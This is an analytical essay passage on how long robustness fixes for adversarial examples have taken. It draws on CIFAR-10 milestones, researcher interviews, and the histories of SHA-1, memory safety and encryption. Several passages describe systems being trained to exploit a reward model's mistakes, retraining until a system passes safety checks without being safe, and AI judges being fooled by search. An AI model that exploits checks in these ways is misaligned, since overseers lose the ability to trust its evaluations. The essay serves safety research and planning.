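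One set of subjective estimates gives a 20% chance of a fix before transformative AI, a 45% chance of one after it, and a 35% chance that none is ever found. An early fix could come from a sudden insight or from steady gains as models improve. The estimates favor a later fix because spending on robustness could grow enormously once much of the economy depends on vulnerable systems, and because AI could do some of the research. But attackers would also benefit from better AI, and intelligence may not guarantee robustness, since people still fall for cults.

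The timing matters because many plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on weaker helper systems. One common helper is a reward model, a network that scores the main system's answers in place of a person. Training pushes the main system towards whatever scores well, including answers that fool the reward model. If robustness comes only after transformative AI, the helpers will still be vulnerable when developers need them most.

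In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give a different reason to start early: safety measures need years of scrutiny as well as expert review. They cite Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which passed peer review and was accepted for years before anyone found the flaw. They also point out that the internet's designers didn't plan for security, and that decades of patches have not made it secure.

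The history of broken defences supports the call for scrutiny, but a defence isn't scrutinised just because years have passed. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation about eight months after its release, and the re-test of "Ensemble everything everywhere" took three months. Other defences were trusted for longer mainly because nobody had tried to break them.

### Fixing problems as they appear

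AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed several relatively optimistic researchers in 2019. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, reports that their optimism often came from expecting AI to improve gradually and people to fix problems as they found them.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah very roughly estimated a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those already worried about it. His main reason was that, if progress is gradual, AI systems should fail in minor ways before they can fail catastrophically. He expected researchers to notice and correct the underlying fault, because nobody wants to build a system that kills everyone.

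In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that machine-learning researchers commonly expect to try many things and solve most problems that come up. Christiano also cautioned against reading much into early failures, because cleanly stated problems about algorithms usually turn out to be either solvable or impossible, often within ten years. Factoring large numbers is one of the few that still look very hard after a decade of work.

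Both said that evidence about how people have handled comparable problems could change their minds. Adversarial examples are a useful case because the first half of Shah's story came true. Classifiers failed harmlessly and in public, researchers noticed, and many tried to remove the underlying fault. Bergal sees the main disagreement as whether developers will correct faults or work around them and carry on. The history of adversarial examples raises a question about ability as well as willingness, because researchers who wanted a real fix couldn't find one.

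Shah also stressed that "gradual" doesn't have to mean slow in calendar time. If AI went from minor failures to dangerous ones in three years, people would have a clear warning, but a fix that took as long as the first lasting defence against adversarial examples would arrive too late.

Adversarial examples fit Christiano's pattern badly. After thirteen years, nobody has solved the problem or proved it impossible, and scores have risen slowly, as Christiano describes for factoring. But it may not count as a clean problem, because the correct label depends on what people see, and no formula defines what counts as a cat. Shah argued similarly in a newsletter on the interviews, agreeing with Christiano about clean problems but saying that AI risk might take longer to solve because it has no formal statement.

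### How long each step took

Times in the table start from December 2013, when the problem became widely known. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All except those in the certified row come from AutoAttack, which researchers later ran on the older networks too.

| Milestone | Date | Time since December 2013 | Best robust accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defence that held (adversarial training with PGD) | June 2017 | 3.5 years | 44.04% |
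| Re-test that confirmed it | February 2018 | just over 4 years | 44.04% |
| Standard test (AutoAttack) | March 2020 | just over 6 years | 59.53% |
| Best certified accuracy (SortNet with generated pictures) | 2023 | over 9 years | 41.78%, proven |
| Best score on RobustBench | mid-2024 | 10.5 years | 73.71% |
| Best AutoAttack score that no stronger attack has lowered | early 2025 | about 11 years | 74.97% |
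| Today | December 2026 | 13 years | 74.97% |

How long a fix took depends on what counts as one. A lasting improvement took three and a half years, and a network that classified most adversarial images correctly took between five and six.

No network has yet reached human-level accuracy, which is about 90%. Even if scores kept rising at their 2020 to 2024 rate, none would reach it until late 2032, 19 years after the problem became known.

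It may be impossible to match the best ordinary classifier on this test, because some attacked pictures no longer clearly show the labelled object. A network that classified pictures exactly as people do could still fall short by getting those wrong.

When a defence became worth using depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose all errors are equally harmful and the alternative is today's best ordinary classifier. The 2017 method then gives fewer errors overall only if attackers tamper with more than about 22% of the pictures. The threshold is about 7% for the 2024 leader and 5% for the transformer that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. A service under constant attack could thus have benefited from the first lasting defence. If attackers tamper with only 1% of a service's pictures, it would still do better with the ordinary classifier, unless an error on an attacked picture is at least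 five times as harmful as any other.

We can't tell from CIFAR-10 scores whether anyone has met Gleave and McLean's standard, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what a system controls. The claim that there is still no fix after thirteen years is therefore true by the two strictest standards, human-level accuracy and parity, but not by every reasonable one.

### How far one case generalises

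People cite adversarial examples partly because the problem is unsolved. If someone had found a complete fix in 2015, researchers would never have written 16,000 papers on the subject, and nobody would give talks about it. The amount of effort makes the case striking, but it is partly a result of the failure to find a fix. To estimate fairly how long fixes take, we would need to start with all the faults in AI that researchers knew about in, say, 2013, including those they soon fixed. Without such a list, adversarial examples can show that a fix isn't guaranteed, but we can't use them to estimate how long fixes take on average.

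The fault extends well beyond image classifiers. Gleave and McLean describe an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The attackers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. They had chosen Go because they expected such programs, which are trained to resist an opponent, to be unusually hard to exploit. This shows that the same kind of fault is widespread, but not that other kinds would take as long to fix.

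Many faults also don't need a fix that works in the worst case. One is unfairness, which was Shah's example of a problem that researchers have responded to with a large amount of work. A system that treats fewer people unfairly is better even if it still makes mistakes, but removing half of a classifier's adversarial examples may achieve little if an attacker can easily find the other half.

The comparison therefore depends on whether a person or a training process will search for the remaining errors. Gleave and McLean point out that the attack on KataGo started from a network with random weights, which was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's own training time. Training a system against a reward model creates similar pressure to find the reward model's mistakes, even if nobody intends an attack. The history of adversarial examples is a much poorer guide to faults that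 cause harm only by chance.

Progress may also have been slow because the field chose a bad target. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against focusing too much on any one simplified problem. They suggested studying attackers who can send only a few queries, and systems such as cars that can compare images from several cameras. Defenders may do better under those conditions than against an attacker who knows all of the model's weights.

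Secrecy has not been enough to protect commercial models. In 2026, attackers fooled them with pictures made using public models. Researchers can't know in advance which simplification of a problem will be useful. If a new field spends years on a poor one, those years still count towards the time to a fix. Alignment researchers agree even less on what to measure.

### Weak pressure and partial fixes

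Few companies have lost much money to adversarial examples, so thirteen years of mostly academic work may be a poor guide to what industry could do if it tried hard. According to Bergal, Adam Gleave told AI Impacts that researchers probably wouldn't put much effort into building reliable systems until they faced strong outside or commercial pressure. Gleave and McLean later suggested that spending on robustness could one day match all of today's spending on information security.

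Shah made a similar argument in the discussion below the newsletter. A reader complained that machine-learning researchers often settle for superficial fixes, such as image generators that produce attractive pictures but leave out whole categories. Shah replied that this happens when the results don't immediately matter, and that nobody would ignore compelling evidence that a system was about to kill everyone.

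That may be right, but it reduces the value of early notice. An early warning comes before the fault has done serious harm, so few people will pay to fix it. If serious work starts only after the first serious harm, the time left before a catastrophe could be much shorter than thirteen years. More money might not be enough. According to the CIFAR-10 scaling law, nobody could afford the computation that current methods need for human-level accuracy, so the money would have to lead to new ideas.

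A complete fix may not be necessary. Companies already get by with weak classifiers by adding bans, human checks and other protections. Some adversarial examples are also tolerable. Gleave and McLean give the example of a driverless car that can be tricked by stickers on road signs into circling the block, but never into crashing.

Whether a partial fix is good enough depends largely on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts. An attacker who loses access after the first failure has a 1% chance of success, while one who can make 500 independent attempts has a 99% chance. Gleave and McLean worry that training will give AI systems many attempts. If an expensive system fails a safety check, its developer will probably adjust the training and run the check again, which could eventually produce a system that passes without being safe.

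Their preferred response is to design alignment methods that still work when some of the helpers are vulnerable. Developers could use several different checks and keep them separate from training. They could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and resume training with an updated helper, so that the same trick wouldn't work again. If three checks each miss a problem 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so the errors may be correlated, and the real figure could be much closer to 10%.

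### Finding a fix and deploying it

Some computer security problems have longer histories, which help distinguish the time it takes to find a fix from the time it takes to deploy it.

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on nobody being able to make two files with the same fingerprint. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method for finding such a pair about 2,000 times faster than by brute force. The US standards agency NIST had already published a stronger replacement, SHA-256, in 2002. The Chrome and Firefox browsers nevertheless accepted SHA-1 certificates from public websites until early 2017. In February 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first actual pair of matching files. NIST has told US government agencies to stop using SHA-1 by the end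 of 2030. Even with a fix available from the start, deployment took 12 years on the web and is due to take more than 25 in government.

Memory-safety errors lasted much longer without a practical fix. Programs in languages such as C can accidentally read or write outside the memory set aside for their data, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of a computer. James Anderson described the danger in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and the Morris worm exploited such an error in 1988 to spread across the early internet. Languages that prevent these errors have existed for decades, but they usually made programs slower or gave programmers less control over the machine. Rust largely avoids both drawbacks by doing most of the checking before the program runs. Its first stable version came out in 2015, 43 years after Anderson's study.

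Deployment then took more years, because companies had huge amounts of old code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, after its programmers began writing most new code in safer languages. They didn't have to rewrite all their old code, because code tends to have fewer undiscovered flaws the longer it has been in use.

Adversarial examples today resemble memory errors before Rust. Adversarial training is a partial remedy, but it lowers accuracy and takes more computation, which discourages people from using it. The replacement of SHA-1 is a better guide to what might happen after someone finds a complete fix with little effect on accuracy or computation. Deployment could be faster for an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, since the developer can replace it for every user at once. Updating models in cars and cameras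 would take longer.

Gleave and McLean find some hope in the history of encryption. For centuries, codebreakers defeated one cipher after another. DES, introduced in 1975, was no longer secure by 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, AES, became a standard in 2001, and nobody has found a practical way to break it. A contest can therefore look endless for a very long time and then end in the defender's favour.

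Cipher designers, however, can double the number of keys an attacker must try by adding one bit to the key, which makes very little extra work for the user. Classifier designers have no comparable setting, and making a classifier more robust usually reduces its accuracy or takes a great deal of computation. A classifier also has to agree with people about what a picture shows, while a cipher only has to scramble a message and restore it.

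### AI systems that do research

All these histories come from periods when people did nearly all the research, and that has changed. In November 2026, an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run (*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, November 2026). How long people have failed to solve a problem is now a much weaker guide to how much longer it will stay unsolved.

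Mathematics suits AI systems unusually well because a computer can check a proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson notes that the program Lean certified the proof and that human experts have understood it. A system can make a million bad attempts and lose only computing time, because the checker rejects them all.

No such checker exists for accuracy under attack. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 new defences, of which one in 100,000 is a real advance, and the standard test wrongly passes one in 1,000. On average, ten false successes and only 0.1 real advances would pass, so nearly every defence that passed would be a false success. Testing more ideas would increase the number of false successes. These can also occur without automation, as with MeanSparse, whose gain under AutoAttack vanished under a more suitable attack.

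AI can also help check defences. Agents broke 37% of the real defences in *AutoAdvExBench* in 2025, and better agents could re-test every promising idea for a fraction of the cost of two days of an expert's work. That would remove many false successes, though a failed attack still wouldn't prove that a defence works. Using a second AI model as the judge raises the problem Gleave and McLean describe, because a system that keeps searching for defences the judge will approve may find ones that exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of ones that work.

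For language models, the difficulty starts earlier, with deciding what counts as a harmful answer. AI research might therefore speed up work on the problems that are easiest to check but help much less with alignment.

If research done by AI systems shortens the wait for a fix, the effect should appear first in certified accuracy. This is the measure of robustness most like a mathematical proof, because a program can check it and the result is permanent. An AI system could try thousands of network designs on small pictures and keep only those that beat the current record of 41.78%. Training each network would still take computing time, and the result would cover only one norm and perturbation budget.
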